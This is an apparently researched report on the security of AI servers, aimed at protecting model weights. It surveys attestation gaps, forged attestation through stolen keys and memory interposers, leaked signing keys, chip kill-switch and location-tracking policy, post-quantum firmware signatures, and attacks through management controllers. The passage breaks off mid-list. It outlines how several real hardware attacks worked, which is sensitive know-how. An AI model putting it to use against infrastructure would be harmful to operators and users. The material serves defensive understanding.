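Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, around this problem. The service runs on servers with Apple's own chips and handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or other Apple device can run. Apple records the hash of every production release in a public log that it can add to but not secretly edit, and publishes the software images so that researchers can inspect them. The user's device checks a server's attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it.

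To install a version that saved users' requests, Apple would first have to log it where researchers could find it. Apple also says the servers keep no user data after answering and have no remote login through which its staff could see requests. A separate company relays the traffic to hide users' internet addresses, which makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised server. Apple has released the source code of some components and a tool for running the software on a Mac, and it offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

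Where source code is unavailable, researchers still have to examine compiled programs, and they could miss a subtle backdoor. Users also depend on Apple for the chips and for the certificates that identify genuine servers. To reduce the risk of tampering, Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and checks the servers again when they reach the data centre.

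Other companies have since built similar services. Meta announced Private Processing in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp. It runs on confidential VMs and NVIDIA GPUs and also relies on a public log of software hashes. Later that year, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs.

### What a valid report can miss

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If NVIDIA's current driver has an unreported flaw, its hash still matches the reference value and the key service still releases the weights to it. The company's own serving software could also have a flaw that lets a user extract the weights.

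The report also describes the machine at one moment, usually when it starts. NVIDIA calls the check a one-time event that adds no delay to individual requests. Like Secure Boot, attestation therefore does not detect an attacker who breaks in later, when the decrypted weights are already accessible. A key service could request new reports regularly, but they would reveal only changes that the hardware measures.

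Measurements can have gaps too. Shen and Qin describe an attack by Takekoshi and colleagues (2025) that used ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs. The host supplies these tables to the confidential VM, but the start-up measurements did not include them. A malicious host could use them to run code in the VM's kernel while the report still looked correct.

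The verifier also depends heavily on the vendor. NVIDIA issues the GPU's certificates, decides which ones to revoke, publishes the reference values and runs the online service it recommends for checking reports. A customer can run the check locally instead, but NVIDIA warns that local revocation data may be out of date, and the reference values still come from NVIDIA. Relying on NVIDIA is reasonable for a customer whose main worry is the cloud provider, but the check offers no protection if NVIDIA makes a mistake or an attacker gains control of its signing systems.

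### Stealing AMD's root seed

All of these checks assume that the signing key is still secret. Shen and Qin showed in 2026 that the key may not be secret on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, the first generation with version-based keys. They exploited a flaw in the unchangeable boot code of the processor's security chip to run their own firmware. AMD had acknowledged this flaw in 2021, but nobody had publicly shown how to exploit it. AMD had also blocked reads of the fuses that hold the root seed but had not properly blocked writes, and Shen and Qin used this weakness to work out the seed.

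An attacker who has the root seed can calculate the key for every firmware version and sign a false report that the newest one is running. The attack needs full control of the host's software but no physical access, so a dishonest cloud provider, or an intruder with the same control, could carry it out remotely.

AMD responded that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on the earlier flaw, which it had already disclosed. The attack does depend on that flaw, but a verifier still cannot distinguish a forged report from a real one. AMD's 2021 fix relied on customers noticing old firmware in the report, and the stolen seed defeats that check. NVIDIA's first supported setups for confidential H100s included Milan processors. A company with valuable weights would be wise to refuse to release them to machines with Milan processors.

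### TEE.fail, Battering RAM and WireTap

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that let people with physical access break confidential computing cheaply. Each attack places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory modules and their slots. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail was the first such attack on DDR5, according to The Hacker News (2025).

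The processor encrypts a confidential VM's data before sending it to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the connection can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them, and sometimes work out a secret from the pattern. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can access protected data through the second address. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major cause of both attacks. Intel's earlier protection for PCs changed the encryption with every write but covered only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up the changing encryption to support up to a terabyte on servers.

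In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the key behind Intel's attestation reports from a fully updated server and could then sign any report they liked. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating.

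The attack also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without touching a GPU. Normally the processor's report shows that trustworthy software in the VM is communicating with the GPU. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge that report, they presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own and ran AI workloads with no protection while passing both checks.

In the key service example, an attacker might not need access to the cloud provider's building. They could buy a server, extract its key at home and request the weights from there. A service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would send them the weights.

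Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope because they never promised to protect against someone with this kind of physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update. AMD sometimes fixes attacks that it considers out of scope, but firmware cannot replace the encryption circuits. In December 2025 it released firmware updates for a different physical attack, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes those updates as extra protection.

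The vendors' position is defensible for a large data centre with guards and cameras, where installing an interposer unnoticed would be difficult. It is less convincing for customers who use confidential computing because they do not trust the operator, whose own technicians open servers as part of their job.

Chuang and colleagues recommend that verifiers check where a machine is, or keep a list of individual processors known to be in secure places and accept only those. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organization endorse the machines it is responsible for. An AI company can do this fairly easily, since it usually knows which servers it has rented. A list would stop the attacker with a server at home and would also help against a stolen AMD root seed, because the seed belongs to one chip. It would not stop a technician who attacks a processor on the list.

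## Who holds the signing keys, and what power do they give?

Every signature check shifts trust to whoever holds the private key. An AI server accepts signatures from several companies, and each can change a different part of it.

| Who holds the key | What they sign | What a thief could do with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker, such as NVIDIA or AMD | Firmware for its chips | Run altered firmware on every chip that accepts the key |
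| Server maker | UEFI firmware and changes to the Secure Boot keys | Replace that firmware or decide which boot software may run |
| Operating-system vendor, such as Microsoft or Red Hat | Bootloaders, kernels and drivers | Start a malicious kernel or load a malicious driver |
| Operator | Its own kernels and drivers | The same, but only on the operator's servers |

Someone who steals a signing key also needs a way to get a file signed with it onto the server, such as administrator rights. But thousands of companies own servers that accept the same NVIDIA or Microsoft key, so one theft could put them all at risk.

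### How companies keep signing keys

Careful companies keep private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device. Staff send it a file's hash and get back a signature, so the key never has to leave the device. Companies often keep their most important key offline and use it only to certify lesser keys, which sign everyday releases. Many also require several people to approve each use of that key. If someone steals a lesser key, the company can revoke it and certify another.

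A hardware security module (HSM) stops thieves from copying a key, but it will sign malicious code if the request appears legitimate. In 2020 Russian intelligence hackers inserted a backdoor into SolarWinds' network software while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the software with its own key, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A company therefore has to protect the computers that build its firmware as carefully as it protects the key.

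If a key leaks, the company has to stop devices from accepting it. D'Onghia and Lioy point out that this often means updating the firmware with a new public key. That is impossible if the chip accepts only one key and the factory burned it into the hardware. Chips that accept several keys, such as NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, avoid this problem.

### The NVIDIA certificates stolen in 2022

In February 2022 the extortion group LAPSUS$ broke into NVIDIA's network. NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and proprietary information and were leaking them online, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. The group reportedly took about a terabyte of data, including chip schematics, firmware and two certificates for signing Windows software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now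 Being Used by Malware*. The private keys leaked with the certificates, so anyone could sign a program as NVIDIA. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reports that the first malware signed this way appeared one day later.

Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. Windows still accepted them for drivers because Microsoft does not want hardware to stop working when a certificate expires. Computers with Secure Boot would normally have had more protection, but Microsoft had made an exception for certificates created before July 29, 2015, and the newer NVIDIA certificate was created two days before that date.

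Microsoft could have made Windows reject the certificates, but this might also have blocked genuine older NVIDIA drivers. In the first days after the leak, a Microsoft vice president instead explained how administrators could configure Windows to load only certain NVIDIA drivers. ThreatDown noted that antivirus software could recognize the malware despite its signature.

GPUs check their firmware against different keys, so the thieves could not use these certificates to sign GPU firmware. A leak of the firmware keys would be much worse for AI companies, because an attacker could then get past the GPU's own verified boot.

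### PKfail: test keys in finished products

American Megatrends International (AMI) writes UEFI firmware that many device manufacturers adapt for their own products. AMI gave them sample code with a test platform key, the top-level key in Secure Boot. It apparently expected them to replace the key, since test certificates carried labels such as "DO NOT TRUST" and "DO NOT SHIP", but many manufacturers shipped products with the test key still in place.

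In 2024, the security company Binarly found the private half of one test key, as it reports in *PKfail untrusted platform keys undermine secure boot on UEFI ecosystem*. Someone, probably an employee of a firm that builds devices for other brands, had published it on GitHub in a file protected by a four-character password. An attacker with this key and administrator rights on an affected machine could add their own certificate to the allowed list or remove entries from the revoked list. Secure Boot would then accept the attacker's bootkit even though it was still enabled.

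Binarly then searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found 22 test keys. More than 10% of the images used one, as did 8% of those from the most recent four years. The earliest affected image dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024. The keys affected almost 900 device models, including some business devices.

Binarly also released a free scanner. Users uploaded 10,095 images, and 791 (about 8%) contained an untrusted key, according to the conference slides for *PKfail* (2024). People who suspected a problem may have been more likely to upload images, but the result is close to what Binarly found itself.

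Binarly reported the problem to CERT/CC on April 17, 2024, and published it on July 24. CERT/CC advised owners to install new firmware from their manufacturer and pointed to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key. Some manufacturers had already avoided the problem on some models. Dell, for example, shipped a test key in its XPS 8960 desktop, but its firmware on other models replaced the test key with Dell's own.

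A platform key can be replaced because it is stored in rewritable memory. In 2023 Binarly found that several manufacturers' products relied on Intel Boot Guard keys that had leaked. A firmware update cannot replace those keys because they are fixed in hardware.

Both cases resulted from poor key management, and neither required breaking the cryptography. Binarly recommends that manufacturers generate their own platform keys and store them in hardware security modules (HSMs). Buyers can check for test keys before accepting servers.

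### Could NVIDIA switch off its chips?

A signing key also gives power to its rightful owner. NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so NVIDIA could release a version that reports the chip's location or stops working after a certain date, and buyers could not edit the firmware to remove this feature. They could refuse the update, but would then miss its security fixes.

China raised this concern publicly on July 31, 2025, when its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

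China had some reason to worry, because US lawmakers had proposed mandatory location tracking that May and Chinese buyers cannot inspect NVIDIA's closed firmware to rule out hidden features. But the proposal is weak evidence that the H20 already had such features, since Congress would have less need to require features the chip already had.

NVIDIA denied the accusation. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it states that its chips have no kill switches, meaning controls that can disable a chip remotely, and argues that they never should. Anyone who gained control of a kill switch could use it, and NVIDIA's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as data centres. NVIDIA compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in government access,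 in which researchers found serious flaws.

The leaks described above support NVIDIA's argument against kill switches. A kill switch needs a secret or service to trigger it, and companies have failed to protect important secrets before. If such a secret were stolen, an AI company could lose its whole fleet at once. But NVIDIA's ability to sign firmware already creates part of this risk. Its denial that its chips have a kill switch covers the chips as they are now, and buyers have to trust that future firmware will not add one.

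The H20 now matters less to NVIDIA's business. By August 2026, NVIDIA's revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres was close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The US debate has moved towards checking where chips are, which does not require the ability to turn them off.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

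One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies to a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it with a private key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, and a relay in Singapore could not sign the server's nonce without the chip's key. The method fails if someone extracts that key, as researchers have done with Intel and AMD processors. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The missing replies would be suspicious but would not reveal where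 the chip is.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced chips exported from the United States. The original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. Chip makers would also have to report suspected smuggling. A later draft allows data centre inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

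Supporters want the checks because smuggling is common and hard to trace. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers with its chips had been smuggled into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which the smuggler might be a customer of a customer's customer (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that companies, rather than the government, would prove where the chips are, and that inspections would suit data centres without an internet connection.

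Opponents doubt that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an earlier letter, it and other trade groups asked for a full technical review before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Transformer also notes that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips may buy from someone else. This concern is reasonable even if the tracking works as promised, because customers cannot easily verify that it does nothing more.

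The claim that tracking chips is infeasible has become hard to defend. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to working prototypes on H100s and argues that nobody can test the technology worldwide, as the trade groups want, until someone deploys it. Google already tracks the AI chips in its data centres, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could track chips. NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this.

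NVIDIA then began requiring location checks itself. On November 30, 2026, it said that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, the GPU monitoring software it had announced in December 2025. The software estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will also inspect some sites in person. NVIDIA has not said what happens to companies that refuse. The rule goes beyond NVIDIA's position in 2025, when it defended monitoring software partly on the grounds that its use was optional.

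The bill is close to becoming law. A House committee passed it in March 2026, and on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a licence check before the chip could connect. This would do more against smuggling, because it might make a smuggled chip unusable rather than only show that it was missing. But it would also be much closer to a kill switch, because whoever controlled the licences could disable chips by refusing to renew them. An attack on the licensing system might also stop legitimate data centres. NVIDIA's security argument is therefore much stronger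 against this plan than against a check that only measures distance.

### Owner-controlled keys

Operators can depend less on other companies by using their own keys. Replacing the platform key removes a PKfail test key and lets operators decide which boot software their servers accept. Open firmware gives operators more control because they can read the code, build it and sign the result. Coreboot can replace much of a server's UEFI firmware, and OpenBMC can replace the management controller's firmware. But Boot Guard may block coreboot if the server's manufacturer burned in its own key, and NVIDIA's GPUs do not accept firmware signed by operators.

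Caliptra, the open root of trust, lets a chip's owner require its own signature on firmware in addition to the manufacturer's. The manufacturer then cannot change the firmware without the owner's approval, and a thief would need both keys to sign firmware the chip accepts. The owner may still approve closed firmware without knowing everything it does, but it can test each version first and reject a suspicious one.

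An operator that controls its own signing keys needs HSMs and trained staff, and every urgent security fix has to wait for its signature. If it loses the key, it may be unable to update its servers. If it burns its key into the hardware, the servers may be hard to resell. A large AI company can manage this, but a small one may protect its keys less well than Microsoft or Dell would. Some operators already leave a driver-signing key on the server it is supposed to protect.

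Full owner control also conflicts with location checks that run in firmware, because a smuggler who could install any firmware could remove them. Requiring signatures from both the owner and the manufacturer avoids this conflict. The owner can then refuse new firmware but cannot install a version that the manufacturer has not signed.

### Signatures that quantum computers cannot forge

Most firmware signatures rely on RSA or elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to calculate the private key from the public key, though nobody is known to have such a computer yet. Since manufacturers build public keys into their devices, an attacker with such a computer could sign firmware as NVIDIA or Microsoft without stealing a private key.

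Firmware has to change early because hardware lasts for years and nobody can rewrite a boot ROM. D'Onghia and Lioy cite Mosca's inequality, a rule for judging when to start. A system is in danger if:

time to switch + time the system must stay secure > time until a capable quantum computer exists

A website can switch to quantum-resistant signatures with a software update, but a chip manufacturer may need a new chip. Suppose that chip takes three years to bring to market, and customers use each current chip for six. A current chip sold just before the new one comes out will still be running nine years from now. If a quantum computer that can break the old signatures arrives in eight years, attackers will have a year to forge firmware for the older chip.

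In 2022, the NSA set deadlines for US national security systems to adopt quantum-resistant algorithms, in rules called CNSA 2.0. Firmware and software signing should have supported and preferred these algorithms by 2025 and must use only them by 2030. Operating systems have until 2033. New equipment for national security systems must generally comply from January 1, 2027. The rules do not bind commercial AI companies, but they put pressure on suppliers that also sell to the government to adopt the algorithms.

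The next table compares the main options, using sizes from D'Onghia and Lioy for the quantum-resistant ones.

| Algorithm | Signature size in bytes | Quantum-resistant? | Allowed for firmware under CNSA 2.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve P-384 | 96 | No | Only during the transition |
| RSA-3K | 384 | No | Only during the transition |
| ML-DSA | 2,420–4,627 | Yes | Largest version only |
| LMS and XMSS | 2,500–12,000 | Yes | Yes |
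| SLH-DSA | 7,856–49,856 | Yes | No |

D'Onghia and Lioy prefer LMS, XMSS or SLH-DSA for verified boot, because these depend only on hash functions, which researchers have studied for longer than the mathematics behind ML-DSA. In the simplest signature of this kind, the signer creates 256 pairs of secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a file, the signer computes its 256-bit hash and reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the corresponding bit is 0 or 1. Anyone can then check the signature by hashing the revealed numbers and comparing the results with the published hashes.

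The signer must never use the same pairs twice. If it did, an attacker would learn both numbers in a pair wherever the two files' hashes differ, and could combine them to sign other files. LMS and XMSS join many of these one-time keys under a single public key, so the signer must keep a reliable record of which ones it has used. Restoring an HSM from an old backup could erase part of that record. SLH-DSA needs no record, but its signatures are larger and take longer to create. Neither drawback matters much for server firmware, which is usually several megabytes and needs signing only once per release.

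Open hardware designs were the first to adopt post-quantum signatures. OpenTitan can check SLH-DSA signatures during start-up, and Caliptra's second version can require an LMS or ML-DSA signature alongside an elliptic-curve one. An attacker would then have to forge both, which protects against an undiscovered weakness in the newer algorithm.

Much of the hardware in AI servers is further behind. The 96-byte signatures that Tabi reported for two of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips are too short for any of the quantum-resistant algorithms in the table. No update can make these chips' boot ROMs quantum-resistant unless the chips already contain a suitable check that NVIDIA has not yet used. Microsoft's 2023 Secure Boot certificates also use RSA. Microsoft can replace them, but each server's firmware would first have to support a quantum-resistant algorithm. The slow replacement of the 2011 certificates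 suggests that this could take years.

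## What can someone who controls the management controller do?

An attacker who takes over a server's management controller (BMC) can restart the server, send it keystrokes, replace its firmware and, on many models, turn off Secure Boot. Manufacturers gave the BMC most of these powers so that administrators could repair servers remotely.

### A separate computer inside the server

The BMC has its own processor, memory, flash storage and user accounts, and usually runs its own copy of Linux. Engineers call the rest of the server, including the main processor and its operating system, the host. HD Moore explains how the two fit together in the slides for *Lights Out*, a 2026 talk on flaws in these controllers.

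A separate circuit powers the BMC, so it can run while the host is off and stops only when the whole server loses mains power. An administrator can therefore use it to repair a server whose operating system no longer starts, and an attacker can use it while no security software is running on the host.

### What passes between the controller and the host

The table lists the main connections, though a given server may not have all of them.

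| Connection | Who can use it against whom | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| In-band command channel | Host against BMC | Adding BMC accounts, changing passwords, replacing BMC firmware |
| Memory bridges in some BMC chips | Host against BMC | Reading and writing all of the BMC's memory |
| Virtual keyboard, screen and disks | BMC against host | Typing at the console, starting the host from a disk image |
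| Link to the firmware storage | BMC against host | Rewriting UEFI firmware and its settings |
| Direct memory access | BMC against host | Reading and writing the host's memory |
| Internal management bus | BMC and components against each other | Querying and updating GPUs, network cards and power supplies |

The in-band command channel lets software on the host send IPMI commands to the BMC. Someone with root on the host can use it without a BMC password. According to Moore, OpenBMC, for example, gives administrator privilege to every command that arrives this way. HPE's controllers have a similar feature for Redfish. *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019), by the firmware security company Eclypsium, warns that the only remaining barrier to running malicious code on the BMC is the signature check on new firmware, and that some BMCs lack this check.

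This design made sense when the person with root on the host also owned the server. It is dangerous when a customer rents the whole machine or an intruder gains root through a flaw in the GPU driver.

Administrators use the BMC's virtual keyboard and disks to install operating systems. Some Dell servers also run maintenance tools from virtual disks that the BMC supplies each time the host starts. An attacker who controls the BMC can change what those disks contain.

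Some BMCs can also read the host's memory directly. HPE's iLO 4, a controller in older servers, can do so through a 16-megabyte window, without a login or any software on the host. In 2019 researchers used this access to recover the encryption keys of NotPetya, a destructive malware program, from a locked machine. The same kind of access could expose model weights passing through system memory. This access is harder to get on the Supermicro servers that Moore studied, where an attacker must first change protective settings and restart the host. The IOMMU, which limits the memory each device can reach, may also block such access.

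The internal management bus lets the BMC check the temperature of a GPU or update a network card. Moore found that the bus does not authenticate the components on it, and that flaws in some BMC software let a component's reply overrun the BMC's memory. A counterfeit or second-hand card could therefore attack the BMC. A compromised BMC should not be able to install altered firmware on an NVIDIA GPU, because the GPU checks the firmware for NVIDIA's signature. However, it could cut the GPU's power.

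### Destroying a processor by raising its voltage

An attacker can also use power connections to do permanent damage. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) studied a Supermicro X11SSL-CF server board on which the BMC shares a connection with the chip that regulates the main processor's voltage. With root on the host, but no BMC password or physical access, they exploited weaknesses in the BMC's firmware to take control of that voltage.

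Raising the voltage to 2.84 volts, almost twice the processor's maximum of 1.52, permanently destroyed an Intel Xeon. A criminal group could threaten to do this to a company's whole fleet and demand a ransom.

Lowering the voltage caused calculation errors inside Intel SGX, an earlier form of confidential computing that protects the memory of a single program. Intel had already stopped similar attacks by disabling one way for software to change the voltage, but the BMC changed it in a different way. SGX attestation did not reveal the problem, because it does not cover the BMC's firmware.

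Chen and Oswald completed the attack on one model of small server, not on an AI server. Supermicro told them that its next generation of hardware resists the attack because the BMC checks its own firmware and filters commands to the voltage regulator. Intel found that its own server boards were not vulnerable.

Milder sabotage may need less access. Moore found commands in firmware from six manufacturers that nominally let ordinary BMC accounts change an AMD processor's power and temperature limits. An attacker could use them to slow a server down, which an operator might mistake for a cooling fault.

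### Pantsdown: from the host into the controller

*CVE-2019-6260* (2019) describes a flaw nicknamed Pantsdown in the AST2400 and AST2500, two BMC chips made by ASPEED. Andrew Jeffery, Stewart Smith and three colleagues disclosed it in January 2019. Both chips contain bridges that let the host read and write the BMC's memory. ASPEED included them so that developers could recover a BMC with broken firmware or operate one with no firmware. Several bridges are open when the chip starts, and the BMC's firmware has to close them. OpenBMC, AMI and Supermicro firmware had all left some of them open.

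Someone with root on the host could copy the BMC's firmware, add malicious code and write it back. They could also change the BMC's passwords in its memory, or disable it until somebody cut the server's power. They did not need a BMC account or a connection to the management network. Many BMCs had no verified boot of their own, so the owner would have had trouble noticing the altered firmware.

Closing the bridges was awkward because one setting blocked writing but still allowed reading, and blocking both could disable functions that the host needed. OpenBMC's developers therefore let each manufacturer decide whether to turn on the fix. Three years later, Eclypsium found the flaw in data-centre servers made by QCT, according to Vumetric's *Critical 'Pantsdown' BMC Vulnerability Affects QCT Servers Used in Data Centers* (2022). Eclypsium warned that an attacker could move from the host to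 the BMC, and from there across the management network to the BMCs of other servers, so an intruder who starts with one server might reach a whole fleet.

### NVIDIA's study of AMI's firmware

American Megatrends (AMI), the company behind the PKfail test keys, also writes the MegaRAC BMC firmware, which many server manufacturers use. NVIDIA's offensive security team had no source code, so it examined a copy of the firmware taken from a device to find out how far an attacker could get. It found 18 flaws and wrote nine working exploits.

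Some of the flaws helped an attacker who had no account. The BMC took slightly longer to reject a username whose first letters were right, so the team could work out valid usernames by timing the replies. A weakness in IPMI, public since 2013, then gave them enough information to guess the password on their own computers. A separate flaw let them run code on the BMC during a login attempt, before it checked any password.

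Any logged-in user could exploit other flaws. One interface gave access to the user database, which stored encrypted passwords alongside the keys to decrypt them. Another gave access to the memory of the program that handles IPMI commands. The team used it to switch on a hidden download feature and copy sensitive files. The exploits were easier to write because the firmware lacked several standard defences, such as placing programs at unpredictable memory addresses.

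The team then used the BMC's virtual keyboard to change the host's start-up options and get a command line in its operating system, without any user's password. Secure Boot was off on that server.

The team also found an interface that let the BMC read and write the flash chip holding the host's UEFI firmware and settings. In a test, the team turned Secure Boot off by changing those settings. *Breaking BMC* (Tereshkin and Zabrocki, 2023) demonstrated an attack that combined about a dozen flaws. The attack began with almost no knowledge of the BMC and ended with malicious code in the host's flash chip.

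AMI fixed the flaws and coordinated updates with its customers. NVIDIA also issued its own CVE numbers so its customers could act sooner. Manufacturers still have to build AMI's fixes into their products, and operators have to install them.

### Why verified boot depends on the controller

UEFI firmware normally accepts a change to the Secure Boot key stores only if the change carries the right signature. The firmware enforces this rule, so the BMC can bypass it by writing directly to the flash chip. Intel's Boot Guard does not prevent this because it checks the firmware's early code but not its settings, which administrators need to be able to change.

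An attacker with a stolen BMC administrator password may be able to turn off Secure Boot without exploiting a flaw. Someone with access to the virtual keyboard can turn it off in the UEFI setup menu, unless a password protects the menu. Many BMCs also offer a direct command for it. According to NVIDIA's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup*, the company's server fleet management software requires BMCs that can turn Secure Boot on and off, set the boot order and update firmware through Redfish.

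The same flash chip matters for confidential computing. Shen and Qin explain that AMD's security processor loads its firmware from this chip, and that an attacker could try to write a malicious image to it through the BMC while the server is off. An attacker who wanted to steal the root seed of an EPYC Milan processor might therefore start with the BMC instead of the host.

A separate root of trust, like the one for the UEFI firmware in NVIDIA's DGX H100, can check the flash chip before the host starts. If it also controls writes to the chip, it can reject any update without a valid signature, even one from the BMC. On a server without this protection, verified boot depends on the BMC being trustworthy.

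A separate chip that checks only code would still let the BMC turn Secure Boot off, so someone also has to decide who may change the settings. A remote verifier could detect this change from PCR 7, the TPM register that covers the Secure Boot key stores and records whether Secure Boot was on. A key service that checks this register can then withhold model weights from the server. But the TPM does not normally measure the BMC's own firmware, so an attacker who changes only that firmware may go undetected.

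### iLOBleed: malware that faked its own removal

Malware in a BMC, like other firmware malware, survives a reinstall of the host's operating system. Installing new BMC firmware may not remove it either, because the running BMC firmware usually carries out the update.

The iLOBleed malware infected iLO, the BMC in HPE's servers, and could wipe the host's disks. The Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported it in 2021, after finding it in several incidents since 2020. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, the malware blocked the upgrade and displayed a fake one, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. It then showed the new version number, Security Affairs reported. However, the attackers had failed to copy the latest version of HPE's interface, as Hulshof notes in *DIVD-2021-00039*.

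SecurityWeek reported that the victims were in Iran and that nobody had identified the attackers, who apparently used iLO flaws that were already public. An HPE customer wrote in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022) that HPE's support staff had confirmed a patch from 2017. Installing it before an infection might have kept the malware out, but an administrator who tried afterward would have seen only the fake upgrade.

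An operator who suspects a BMC therefore cannot rely on the version number it reports. A separate security chip can check the flash storage, or a technician can rewrite it with external equipment. Replacing the BMC is simpler on some AI servers. In NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, it sits on a plug-in module, so operators can replace it without replacing the motherboard, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

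Attackers can sometimes persist without changing the firmware. Moore found a BMC that restores its configuration from an archive without checking a signature. An attacker could use such an archive to add a program that runs every time the BMC starts and survives a factory reset.

### Cloudborne: firmware left behind by the last customer

A "bare-metal" cloud server is one that a single customer rents whole. When the customer leaves, the provider cleans the server and rents it to someone else. In 2018 Eclypsium tested on IBM's SoftLayer cloud whether a change to the BMC's firmware would survive this cleaning.

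Its researchers rented a Supermicro server, recorded its serial numbers and changed one bit in a comment in the BMC's firmware, which was harmless but easy to recognize. They also added a BMC account with administrator rights, then returned the server. They rented more servers from a different account until they got the same one back. IBM had removed the extra BMC account, but the altered firmware was still there. The BMC's main password was also unchanged, and its logs still showed what the previous customer had done.

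The researchers used an ordinary update tool to write their own version of the firmware, which contained no malware, to the BMC. A criminal could have installed a malicious version the same way, and renting the server for a short time would have cost little.

Eclypsium told IBM about the flaw in September 2018, and IBM responded publicly in February 2019. IBM rated it low severity, arguing that a BMC's limited processing power makes such attacks difficult, according to SC Media. It had seen no sign of abuse, and it said each customer's BMCs were on a separate private network. IBM began reinstalling the firmware on every BMC before reuse, even if the BMC reported the latest version. Eclypsium rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and said it still had access on the morning of February 26, Tech Monitor reported.

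Eclypsium's rating is the more convincing one, although the company sells firmware security products and so has a reason to stress the danger. A BMC does not need much processing power to turn off Secure Boot or read a password from memory. IBM's separate networks would make it harder for an attacker to contact the BMC after returning the server, but malicious firmware could act without further instructions.

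### What GPU rental companies do now

Cloudborne matters more now because many AI companies rent whole servers. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* lists CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda among the companies that promote bare-metal servers for their speed. The gain may be small for some workloads. In research the article cites from VMware, which sells virtualization software, virtual machines reached 94% to 105% of bare-metal performance.

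The best defence is to keep customers away from the BMC. NVIDIA Infra Controller, open-source software for running GPU clouds, treats every host as untrustworthy. NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* says the software disables the in-band channel to the BMC and locks the UEFI settings while a customer has the server, though NVIDIA's *FAQs* says this depends on what each server model supports. The software gives every server its own UEFI password but manages BMC credentials per site. If all of a site's BMCs share a password, anyone who steals it can log in to each of them.

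When a customer leaves, the software restarts the server from its own image and cleans it. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes the main steps:

- It erases the drives.
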